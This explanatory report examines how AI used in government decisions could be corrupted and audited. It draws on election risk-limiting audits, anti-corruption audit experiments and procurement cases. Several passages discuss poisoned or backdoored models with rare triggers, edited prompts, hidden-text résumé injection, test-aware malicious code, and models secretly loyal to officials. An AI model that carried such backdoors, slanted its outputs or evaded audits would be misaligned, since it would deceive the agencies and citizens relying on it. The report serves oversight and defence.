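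Albanian sources disagree about when AI will be introduced into public procurement. Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister of economy and innovation, aims to introduce it by the autumn of next year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a notice from the government's Media and Information Agency. The notice is undated but seems to be from 2026, which would mean autumn 2027. However, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, published on 7 October 2026, had her promising that its use would begin "within autumn". The later date is probably safer, since it comes from the government itself and the notice specifies the year. The notice mentions automating processes, cutting costs and increasing transparency, but doesn't promise that AI will score bids or choose winners.

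In the alleged scheme, therefore, people corrupted tenders by older methods while the AI had no authority over them. This fits the payoff model but doesn't test it, because nobody bothers to corrupt a system that plays no part in the decision. The case is more useful for showing how much money can be at stake. If the favoured companies kept 15% of the €59 million as profit, they would have made about €9 million, close to the €10 million at stake in the tender example. If the group was prepared to kidnap a competitor, as prosecutors allege, it would presumably also have been prepared to pay an administrator to edit a prompt.

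The case also supports Köbis's warning that automation moves discretion to whoever controls the system. If AKSHI had been running a model to score bids in 2025, two of the people with the most control over it would have been officials whom prosecutors now accuse of rigging tenders. Rama told reporters that it is hard to be completely fair "in a country of cousins", and that difficulty would still apply to the people who administer a model.

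### No confirmed poisoning of a government model

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a language model that a public body was using. The closest cases are a claim about DeepSeek's R1, which rests on one blog post and concerns a commercial model, and the changes to Grok's instructions, which affected a company's chatbot but not its training data. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that armed forces' growing reliance on AI analysis opens the way to corrupting data as a military strategy, but this is a warning about what could happen.

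The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose attackers had poisoned 20 government models and each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would know of none is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance would be about one in a million. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well agencies can detect attacks, and the previous section suggests that they would usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Lottery fraud raises the same difficulty. When A&E asked Sand whether undetected fraud was still a problem, Sand questioned how anyone could know.

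Another possible reason for the absence of cases so far is that most government models still only provide information and draft documents, so there has been little to gain from corrupting them. Anyone who wanted to rig a tender in 2025 also had easier ways to do it. Both explanations are consistent with the claim that incentives grow with authority, so the absence of cases can't test that claim.

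The known cases can't show whether tampering grows with delegated authority either, since people noticed them because something had gone wrong. But comparing them shows which other factors varied.

| Target | Authority of the output | Main cost to the attacker | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery generators | Binding | Small for the program's author | A failed attempt to claim a large prize |
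| AI help in peer review | Unofficial advice | Almost nothing | Journalists who noticed hidden text |
| Résumé screening | Differs between employers | Almost nothing | An automated scan |
| Albanian tenders (alleged) | Binding, but decided by officials | Kickbacks and coercion | A criminal investigation |

The number of tampering attempts does not closely match how much authority a system has. The most common attack by far, hiding text in a résumé, targets systems whose power the applicant can only guess at. People seem to try easy tricks on any system that might matter, and to reserve slow, risky schemes for systems where the reward is large. If so, giving a model more authority may change the kind of attack more than the number of attacks. An agency that counts only attempts could then see a steady number of hidden-text attacks and miss a more capable attacker.

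The known cases could also exaggerate the link between authority and tampering, because some tampering is easier to detect. Lotteries film their draw rooms, keep records of every ticket and refuse to pay anonymous winners, so fraud there is more likely to be discovered than a slanted summary in a ministry. To test the link fairly, researchers would need to follow similar systems with different levels of authority, look equally hard for tampering in each, and count the cases they found. Nobody has published such a study of AI in government.

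Someone eventually had to collect the winnings from Tipton's scheme, a weakness that many corrupted public decisions would share. Lottery officials know to check a prize because the winner stands out, but a company that wins one close tender looks like any other successful bidder. Even in the lottery case, proving how the numbers had been fixed required a retired machine that someone had happened to keep. An agency that deletes old versions of its model and prompt when it installs new ones would destroy the same kind of evidence as part of routine maintenance.

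## How do elections protect a count that people want to corrupt?

The lottery investigators were lucky that an old machine had survived, but an election can't depend on luck. The count decides who governs, so corrupting it could be worth far more than a jackpot, and the losing side has to accept the result within weeks. Over the past twenty years, American election experts have worked out how to use counting software without having to trust it.

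### Why experts stopped trying to prove the software correct

After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, and many US counties installed electronic voting machines that kept no paper record. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, point out that an error in such a machine, or a change to its program, could alter the result without a trace. In a recount, officials could only print the same number again.

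*Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, published in July 2003, described how people could vote more than once with homemade smartcards and how an attacker could tamper with ballot layouts and results. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, mention a case where an ordinary mistake did the damage. Officials expected a system to hold 10,000 votes, but it had room for only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

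Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, who worked at NIST, wrote their paper for the committee drafting new federal guidelines for voting machines. They argued that finding every error in such complicated software was practically impossible, so the guidelines should ask for software independence instead. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot change the winner in a way that nobody could detect. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, summarized the idea as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

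Rivest also offered a thought experiment for testing whether a system qualifies, in which an attacker can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A paperless touchscreen fails this test, while hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass because people can recount them without the scanner.

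In the strong form of software independence, officials can also correct a wrong result without holding another election. Paper ballots normally allow this, since a hand count shows who won. But if a state accepts a machine's paper printouts only as evidence of an error, and not as official ballots, officials could discover that the result was wrong and still have to hold the election again. The system would then have only the weak form.

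Rivest and Wack considered other ways to gain confidence in voting software and found them insufficient. Officials can run a mock election on some machines on voting day, but Rivest notes that malicious code might receive a signal indicating whether it is in a test. They can check that each machine runs the approved version, but that version may itself be faulty. They could also have two vendors' systems record every vote, but this would be hard to enforce and the result would still depend on software. The same objections apply to testing a language model or checking its hash, and a second company's model may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

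The principle of software independence became part of the US voluntary voting guidelines in February 2021. Manufacturers now explain how their products comply. For example, VotingWorks' *Software Independence* says that voters mark paper ballots by hand and that auditors can check the company's scanner records against those ballots.

Jamroga and colleagues found gaps in the original definition of software independence. A system that rejected every result would satisfy its literal wording, because the definition doesn't penalize false alarms. They also argue that software independence only makes sense relative to particular checks, which have to be legal and affordable. A system may allow an election to be verified even if nobody verifies it.

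### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper records alone do not protect a count. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) reports that about three quarters of American voters in the 2016 presidential election used systems that produced a paper record they could check, but that no state had adequate rules for keeping the paper safe or comparing it with the electronic results.

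A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots to keep the chance that a wrong result stands at or below a set risk limit. With a limit of 10%, if the reported winner actually lost, there is at least a 90% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count that corrects the result. The overall chance that the final result is wrong also depends on how often the machines report the wrong winner, so it is not the same as the risk limit. The audit cannot overturn a correct result, because only a full hand count can change the winner.

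The procedure that Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe starts with a check of the ballots' custody, because a random sample of forged ballots would only confirm the forged result. Without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, they warn, the audit "might be mere theater". Auditors read the records of who handled the ballots and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Jamroga and colleagues give an example of a strict rule for opening a ballot box, in which auditors compare its seal with a photograph taken at the polling place. If someone has disturbed the seal, the auditors interview everyone who had custody of the box and examine every ballot in it.

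Auditors also need a ballot manifest, which lists where all the ballots are. In Lindeman and Stark's example, 71,026 ballots are stored in 350 numbered batches, and the manifest gives the number of ballots in each batch. A random number between 1 and 71,026 then identifies one paper ballot in one batch.

The draw has to be unpredictable, since an attacker who knew it in advance would need to replace only the few ballots that auditors were going to examine. Bernhard and colleagues suggest a public ceremony in which observers roll dice to create the seed for the random numbers. Tipton's fraud was possible because one insider could predict a seed, which no single insider can do when people from competing parties each roll some of the dice.

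Auditors then draw ballots and keep a running score, $T$, which starts at 1. The most widely used rule for updating the score is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. Suppose the machines report that a candidate won a two-person race with 55% of the vote. Each ballot for that candidate multiplies $T$ by 1.1 (twice 0.55), and each ballot for the opponent multiplies it by 0.9 (twice 0.45). With a 10% risk limit, the auditors stop and accept the result when $T$ reaches 10.

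This rule works because, if the race was really a tie, $T$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each ballot is equally likely to raise $T$ by 10% or lower it by 10%, so on average $T$ doesn't change. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching €10. If the reported winner lost outright, $T$ is even less likely to reach 10. Auditors can therefore check $T$ after every ballot, and stop as soon as it reaches 10, without exceeding the risk limit.

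If the score keeps falling, or the sample becomes too large to be practical, officials count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result. They don't have to find the altered code or identify who altered it. This avoids a problem that weakens deterrence for AI, where an agency might discover a backdoor but never learn who planted it.

### What the audit costs

Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, reproduce the BRAVO formula for the average number of ballots that auditors must draw when the reported result is right. For two candidates and no invalid votes, it becomes

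$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+m)}{\tfrac{1+m}{2}\ln(1+m) + \tfrac{1-m}{2}\ln(1-m)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit and $m$ is the winner's margin as a share of the vote. The top line is how far the logarithm of $T$ has to climb, with a small correction because the last ballot usually carries it slightly past the target. The bottom line is how far it climbs per ballot on average.

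For a 10-point margin and a 10% risk limit, the numerator is $2.303 + 0.048 = 2.350$ and the denominator is $0.00501$, so auditors need about 470 ballots on average. For a 1-point margin, the numerator is nearly the same, at 2.308, but the denominator falls to $0.0000500$, so auditors need about 46,000. The table also gives averages for stricter risk limits.

| Winner's margin | 10% risk limit | 1% risk limit | 0.1% risk limit |
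|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 469 | 929 | 1,389 |
| 2 points | 11,562 | 23,074 | 34,586 |
| 1 point | 46,150 | 92,201 | 138,252 |

The number of ballots auditors must examine depends mainly on how close the race was. A margin one tenth as wide requires about a hundred times as many ballots, while the number of voters hardly matters in a large election. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where he won 61.1% of the vote, by examining roughly 97 of 13.7 million ballots.

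Officials can set a stricter risk limit when the stakes are higher, and this takes little extra work. Suppose one office is worth ten times as much to an attacker as another. Cutting the risk limit from 10% to 1% would offset the difference, because a rigged result would be a tenth as likely to survive the audit. In a race with a 10-point margin, this means checking about 460 more ballots. In the tender example, offsetting a ninefold increase in authority required a penalty more than ten times as large. If AI decisions could be audited the way elections are, a government could give a model much more authority without a matching increase in the work needed to protect it.

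The figures in the table are averages, and an audit with an unlucky draw can take much longer. For a 10-point margin, Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, calculate that half of audits would finish within 332 ballots, but one in ten would need more than 974. Officials also prefer to fetch many ballots at once, in rounds. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests starting with two to four times the average number of ballots, to have about a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Zagórski and colleagues designed a rule for audits done in rounds. For Arizona's 2016 presidential vote, it would have required 5,204 ballots in the first round, compared with 10,732 if BRAVO were applied at the end of the round.

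Auditors can save much more work if the scanner has recorded how it read each ballot. They then draw ballots at random and compare the paper with the scanner's record. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark give a rule under which auditors who find no discrepancies can stop after $4.8/m$ ballots, where $m$ is now the margin divided by all ballots cast. That is 48 ballots for a 10-point margin and 480 for a 1-point margin, instead of 46,000. With a 10-point margin, each ballot that the scanner recorded for the winner but that shows a vote for a loser adds 70 ballots to the required sample.

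### How widely officials use these audits

Risk-limiting audits started in the United States and are still far from universal there. More than 50 Colorado counties used them in 2017. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) lists statewide audits in Georgia and Virginia and pilots in several other states, including Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Some states required an audit before officials could certify a result, while others only allowed one. It is hard to say how many states relied on these audits in the 2025 and 2026 elections, because a pilot in a few counties and a binding statewide check both count as use.

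States that audit don't always do it efficiently. In 2022 Georgia's auditors tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark (2023) estimates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300. IFES, which supports elections around the world, was still considering how countries outside the United States could adopt the technique (IFES, 2021).

### The Mesa County breach

The official in charge of an election system may have the best opportunity to tamper with it. Tina Peters ran elections in Mesa County, Colorado, as its elected clerk. In 2021 she orchestrated a breach of the county's voting equipment, in what The Colorado Sun (2026) describes as a failed attempt to find evidence of electronic vote manipulation.

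The breach took place around a "trusted build", an update of the county's election software. According to California Insider, Peters gave a software technician one man's credentials, and the technician posed as that man to witness the update. The technician also copied the election server before and after it. Data from the copies, including passwords, later appeared on the internet, which prompted an investigation. In August 2024 a jury convicted Peters of several offences, including official misconduct, attempts to influence public servants and conspiracy to commit criminal impersonation.

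The case concerned access and deception, not altered votes. But an insider who can get an impostor into the room during a software update might also be able to install altered software. The paper ballots would then still show who won, unless the insider had tampered with them too. A county clerk may control both the machines and the ballot storage, so software independence gives little protection against a dishonest clerk unless other people also guard the ballots.

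Requiring two people for any access to the equipment makes a breach harder, because an insider needs an accomplice. In Mesa County, the official in charge supplied an impostor as the second person. Suppose one election worker in 20 would help an attacker. If two workers are chosen independently, the chance that both would help is 1 in 400. If a corrupt supervisor picks the second worker, the chance is much closer to 1 in 20. The second person should therefore come from a rival party or another office, and someone other than the supervisor should check that person's identity.

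A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held the ballots or equipment, with times and seal numbers. It shows when the items were unguarded and who was responsible for them, though it doesn't prevent theft. The record is more trustworthy if people who distrust one another sign it. An insider will find it harder to forge an entry if the person who signed it keeps a copy.

Observers from rival parties are useful because they want to find problems. Bernhard and colleagues start by assuming that nobody involved in the election is trustworthy, including officials and vendors, and argue that the result should convince the losers in particular. Rivals can watch the dice rolls, compare the seals and look at each ballot as an auditor reads it, without needing to understand the software.

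Suspicious rivals can also cause harm, as Peters did when she broke the rules while looking for fraud. Observers therefore need enough access to see what is happening and clear limits on what they may touch. The Carter Center, a US organisation that monitors elections, covers both in its guide for observers of these audits. Good evidence also protects honest officials, because they can answer a false accusation with more than their own word.

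Punishment was hard to predict in this case. Tina Peters was sentenced to nine years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentence because the trial judge had improperly considered protected speech, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The court also held that President Trump's attempted pardon was invalid for state crimes. The following month, after pressure from Trump, Colorado's governor shortened the sentence and made Peters eligible for parole from 1 June, according to Michigan Public's *Colorado's Democratic governor will let Trump ally Tina Peters out of prison* (2026). In October she was preparing to ask the US Supreme Court to review the convictions, News Facts Network's *Tina Peters Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado Election Convictions* (2026) reported.

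An insider who expects help from powerful friends may heavily discount the penalty $F$ in the payoff model. Removing the gain from tampering is safer than relying on the penalty. A hand count does this by restoring the correct winner, whether or not the culprit is punished.

### Could an agency audit AI decisions in the same way?

Rivest's thought experiment also applies to government models. Suppose someone secretly replaced the model a ministry uses to score tenders. Could anyone show, using evidence from outside the model, that the wrong company had won? The answer depends on the kind of decision.

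| | Vote count | Benefit claim under fixed rules | Close tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record outside the software | Ballots that voters marked | Claimant's documents and official registers | The bids |
| One right answer? | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Who wants to expose a wrong result? | Losing candidates | Claimants whom the agency wrongly refused | Losing bidders |
| How officials can correct it | Count the ballots by hand | Decide the claim again | Evaluate the bids again |

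A claim for a pension or maternity pay can resemble a ballot. The law sets the conditions, and the claimant's documents show whether they are met. In Brazil, INSS's auditors could find refusals that conflicted with claimants' attachments because the attachments existed independently of the software that decided the claims. An agency would lose this protection if it kept only a model's summary of each file, or if the model's operators could also edit the originals.

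The gain from rigging such decisions would fall sharply if auditors could correct most of them. In the tender example, the corrupt bidder's expected gain is €4.5 million when the model's authority is 0.9. If audits reversed nine out of ten rigged awards, the gain would fall to €450,000. The break-even detection rate would fall from 68% to 14%, slightly below the rate for a model that officials follow only one time in ten. The ministry could therefore keep the efficiency of a model with high authority while giving bidders about as little reason to corrupt it as if it had low authority.

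No such audit exists for tenders, though, because auditors can't always say which award was wrong. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation under rules that officials set in advance. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) treats the paper votes as the "ground truth" and defines the correct result as whatever a full manual count of them shows. But if two bids deserve almost the same score, no paper record settles which one should win, and a new panel of evaluators would only give another opinion.

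Elections do have this problem when candidates tie. Under Rivest's definition, software that breaks ties in different ways doesn't violate software independence, as long as the law would accept any of the outcomes. A corrupted model that settled every close tender in favour of one company could pass the same test. The exception hardly matters in large elections, where ties are very rare, but close calls are much more common in tenders and grants.

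Honest disagreement also makes tampering harder to measure. Suppose a corrupted model gives the wrong answer in 3% of cases. If every case has one right answer, an auditor who rechecks 53 random cases has an 80% chance of finding at least one error. But suppose honest evaluators would disagree with an honest model in 20% of cases, and tampering raises this to 23%. The auditor would need about 1,100 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the ministry in the tender example awards only 200 contracts.

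An agency can make more of its decisions easy to check, as a ballot count is, by writing narrower rules before it sees the applications. Price and delivery time are easy to score by formula, but the quality of a bridge design is not, and a ministry that ignored quality to make checking easier might buy bad bridges.

Another difference is the number of results that need protection. A risk-limiting audit can use a tiny sample because it only has to check who won, and the machines may misread many ballots without changing that. Each benefit claim, however, has its own result, and checking a sample of 500 doesn't correct a wrong refusal outside it. A benefits agency can learn from a sample that something is wrong with its model, but it would then have to reopen the affected claims. That would be a huge task for the half a million claims that INSS's software closed in six months, whereas a ministry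 could re-evaluate 200 tenders.

Rivest also excludes influence that comes before the vote. If a touchscreen shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters, some people may vote differently, but the paper record will still match the votes they cast. Similarly, an official's signed decision may accurately record a judgement that a model's summary has already slanted.

Several parts of the election method can still carry over. The first is to have a different office store evidence that neither the model nor its administrators can change, such as the original applications and a log of the model's output for each case. The log could reduce the work of checking, as a scanner's record of each ballot does, as long as the agency locks the entries before anyone chooses which cases to examine.

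Agencies could also delay the effect of a decision until someone has had a chance to check it. When states require an audit before certification, the audit can find an error before the wrong candidate takes office. A ministry could similarly wait a few weeks before signing a contract. Delay works less well for benefits, because people may need the money immediately.

Public agencies have one advantage over election officials, who must limit the evidence they give voters. A voting system must not let people prove how they voted, because that would make vote-buying and coercion easier. Most applicants for a permit or benefit don't need this protection, so an agency can show them exactly what it recorded and how it reached its decision, and they can check for mistakes. In procurement, trade secrets limit how much bidders can see of one another's files, but an independent examiner could compare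 the files for them.

However, checks by rivals work only when there is a rival. Losing bidders have a reason to study a suspicious award, just as losing candidates have a reason to study a count. Nobody has the same reason to challenge a benefit that the agency wrongly granted, because the claimant is happy and the cost is spread across all taxpayers. If a fraud ring sold approvals through a corrupted model, the agency would have to pay someone to look for the fraud, as governments already do with auditors of public spending.

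## What do audits of public spending show about deterrence?

Governments employ auditors to look for fraud that no rival has a reason to report. Economists have tested how well this works by randomly varying officials' chances of being audited. These experiments, none of which involved AI, measured how people who could steal public money responded when an audit became more likely.

### Missing money in Indonesian roads

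*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant. The grants were typically about $8,800, more than a village's normal annual budget. The national audit agency usually examined about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely examine their project and read out the findings at a public meeting.

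To estimate what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes in it and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material goes missing in honest construction. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported spending.

In villages with the normal audit risk, 27.7% of the road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Across several methods of calculation, the reduction was about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

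Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because an audit rarely led to punishment. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of these problems were breaches of procedure, such as improper tendering or missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending in those villages fell to about 6%.

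For the payoff model, this means that the chance of catching an attacker has at least three parts:

$$q = p_a \times p_e \times p_s$$

Here $p_a$ is the chance of an audit, $p_e$ the chance that the audit produces usable evidence, and $p_s$ the chance that the authorities then act on it. Suppose a ministry audits every tender its model scores, finds usable evidence in 30% of the corrupt cases, and acts in two thirds of those cases. Then $q$ is 20%. In the tender example, that deters the bidder when the model's authority is 0.1, where the break-even detection rate is 16%, but not when it is 0.9, where the break-even rate is 68%.

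Olken also tried to get more villagers to check the projects themselves. In some villages, the research team arranged for hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Neither measure significantly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, but not from materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken tentatively suggests that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while nobody had much to gain personally from asking about materials.

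### Random audits in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and checking how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in each place, and the agency published their findings online.

In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) describe an experiment they designed with the CGU. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities at random and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. This gave each municipality a 25% risk of an audit, compared with about 5% in the rest of the country. In the audits, the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower in the high-risk group than in municipalities with the normal risk, and the share of audited money involved in such corruption was about 10 points lower.

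Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose suppliers. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher audit risk had no effect on them.

The same threat had no measurable effect on local health services, although patients reported closed clinics and missing doctors. Zamboni and Litschig give two reasons. A corrupt purchasing official risked prison, while a health worker who didn't turn up risked at most losing the job. Officials also had to document every step of a purchase, whereas a clinic's staff could deny a patient's complaint. The threat also didn't affect a cash benefit for poor families, but auditors found few violations in that programme even at the normal risk of an audit. Zamboni and Litschig suggest this was because neighbours and programme managers could easily see a family's income and number of children.

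An agency that keeps a full record of each case its model handles would resemble the Brazilian purchasing offices. One that keeps only the final decision would be more like the clinics, and auditing it more often might achieve little.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, asked whether the effect of an audit lasts. They compared municipalities that the lottery had picked for the first time with others it had picked before. Corruption was about 8% lower in places with an earlier audit. This reduction is relative, so it is much smaller than the eight percentage points in Indonesia. It also reflects the effect of a past audit rather than a higher chance of a new one, because both groups faced the same chance.

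An audit made later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' behaviour to the data and attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of such legal action. News of audits also spread, and where there were local media, each additional neighbouring municipality that the CGU audited reduced corruption by 7.5%.

Simulations with the same model allow a rough comparison of detection and punishment. Raising the legal penalties for corruption by 10% reduced it by about 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% reduced it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors, who could not run again. This gives some support to spending on detection before threatening harsher penalties, at least for officials who still have a career to protect.

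Both Brazilian studies measured corruption by what the CGU's auditors found, so officials who had only become better at hiding it would have looked more honest. Avis and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Better concealment would be harder to rule out for government models, because if an agency finds fewer backdoors after stepping up its tests, the reason may be that attackers know the tests.

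The people who run a monitoring system can also disable it. Zamboni and Litschig describe an Indian programme in which a charity recorded whether nurses were at work. Absences fell at first, but its administrators undermined the programme, and within 18 months it had stopped working. An agency that lets a model's administrators manage its audit logs would be vulnerable in the same way.

### Where the corruption went instead

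The Indonesian auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not ask who had been hired. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of local government officials were about eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project than in other villages. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was about 14 points. Both effects are large, given that only 30% of all households surveyed had such work.

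Olken considers the increased hiring of relatives suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with a less profitable one. A project head who fears an audit may hire relatives because he trusts them, but Olken found no similar increase in hiring among people with many other social ties in the village, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

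In Chile, audits pushed honest and dishonest officials alike towards a less transparent way of buying. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, studied purchases by public bodies in 2011 and 2012. The national comptroller chose which bodies to audit partly by a secret score, based mainly on their size. Bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than otherwise similar bodies just below it.

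Above the cutoff, the share of spending that went through open auctions was seven to nine percentage points lower. Direct contracts, in which officials pick the supplier, rose by six to eight points. Crossing the cutoff only made an audit more likely, so the effect of an actual audit was probably larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much larger. Officials justified more than half of the increase in direct contracts as emergencies, a reason they were known to overuse.

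To find out why, the comptroller's staff audited another 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check they made.

| | Auctions | Direct contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per purchase | about 51 | about 19 |
| Problems found per purchase | about 4.5 | about 1.8 |
| Purchases with a problem serious enough for a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auctions have more steps and leave more paperwork, so auditors working from a checklist had more to criticise. Few buyers expected to be dismissed or prosecuted over such findings. Even so, 73% of the 213 who answered a survey thought the consequences would be at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. They worried about reprimands, extra work and their careers.

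The shift had drawbacks for the public. More contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices rose by 10% to 15% for the small group of products the researchers could compare. The audits' effect on buying methods had roughly halved by the following year.

Rules for AI could create the same incentive. If an agency has to document and test every model it declares, but nobody checks employees who paste files into a chatbot, staff have a reason to prefer the chatbot. If a ministry audits its tender model heavily, officials might also award more contracts without it. If they moved 8% of the 200 contracts in the tender example to direct awards, 16 contracts worth €800,000 to the corrupt bidder would bypass the audited process, and bribing an official might be the cheapest way to win them.

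Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the steps in an auction, examining officials' reasons for avoiding one more closely, or auditing direct contracts more often. The comptroller responded to their findings by auditing direct contracting more heavily. In Brazil, higher audit risk reduced corruption most in these less competitive purchases, so the Chilean result supports auditing the alternatives to auctions as well, rather than auditing less. But Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out that Brazilian officials had moved their corruption to money the federal auditors didn't examine, or had postponed it until the risk fell.

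### Who pays the auditor?

Governments paid the auditors in Indonesia, Brazil and Chile. In many other fields, including parts of software security, companies choose and pay their own examiners.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the reports were largely worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but when independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% exceeded it. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

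The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The same audit firms reported higher pollution under the new system than when factories paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest cut their pollution the most.

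Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. They argue that each part supports the others. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would help less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. The regulator also had real power. In the year before the experiment, it ordered electricity or water disconnected at about 10% of the factories.

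A government that buys AI could copy most of this by assigning testers to suppliers at random and paying them from a common fund. Repeating the measurements is harder, because two testers may both miss the same backdoor. The government could instead occasionally plant a backdoor in a model, give the model to a tester, and see whether the tester reports it.

### The cloud-security assessors

The US government still lets technology companies pay the firms that assess their security. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies normally goes through a security programme called FedRAMP, which relies partly on outside assessors that the company hires. ProPublica reported in an investigation of Microsoft's cloud services that the Defense Department relies on such assessors too.

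In 2026 ProPublica described how this worked for GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking for diagrams of where the system encrypted data moving between servers. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. This back channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but the need for it suggests that the official reports were not fully independent.

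In late 2024 the reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and stands by its products, and Kratos stands by its official assessment. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says it has since strengthened the programme's oversight.

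The FedRAMP case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because it is a single case and much of the account comes from former reviewers. It also involved missing information, not readings that an auditor had invented. But the Gujarat regulator could punish a factory, while FedRAMP felt unable to refuse a product that much of the government already depended on. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents the move to cloud computing as a warning for agencies now adopting AI. If an agency tests a model only after thousands of employees rely on it, nobody may be willing to withdraw it, even if the tester is honest.

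### Can a government judge models that might favour it?

Paying testers from public funds makes them depend on the government instead of the supplier. This arrangement worked in Gujarat because the regulator wanted accurate readings. In Indonesia and Brazil, national auditors checked villages and municipalities. These experiments don't show whether auditors would be as honest about the leaders they work for.

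FAI discusses this problem in its 2026 commentary on secret loyalties. The US government's main testers of AI models, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that secretly favours the president or another senior official in their own branch.

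AI companies have strong reasons to please the executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The executive branch also controls export licences for the chips they need, enforces competition law and decides which products meet the security rules for federal use. FAI argues that a company could slant its model without being ordered to, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Officials who have access to a model in order to check it can also use that access to influence it.

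FAI cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Much of that pressure was public, but a secret loyalty would be much harder for the press or a court to discover.

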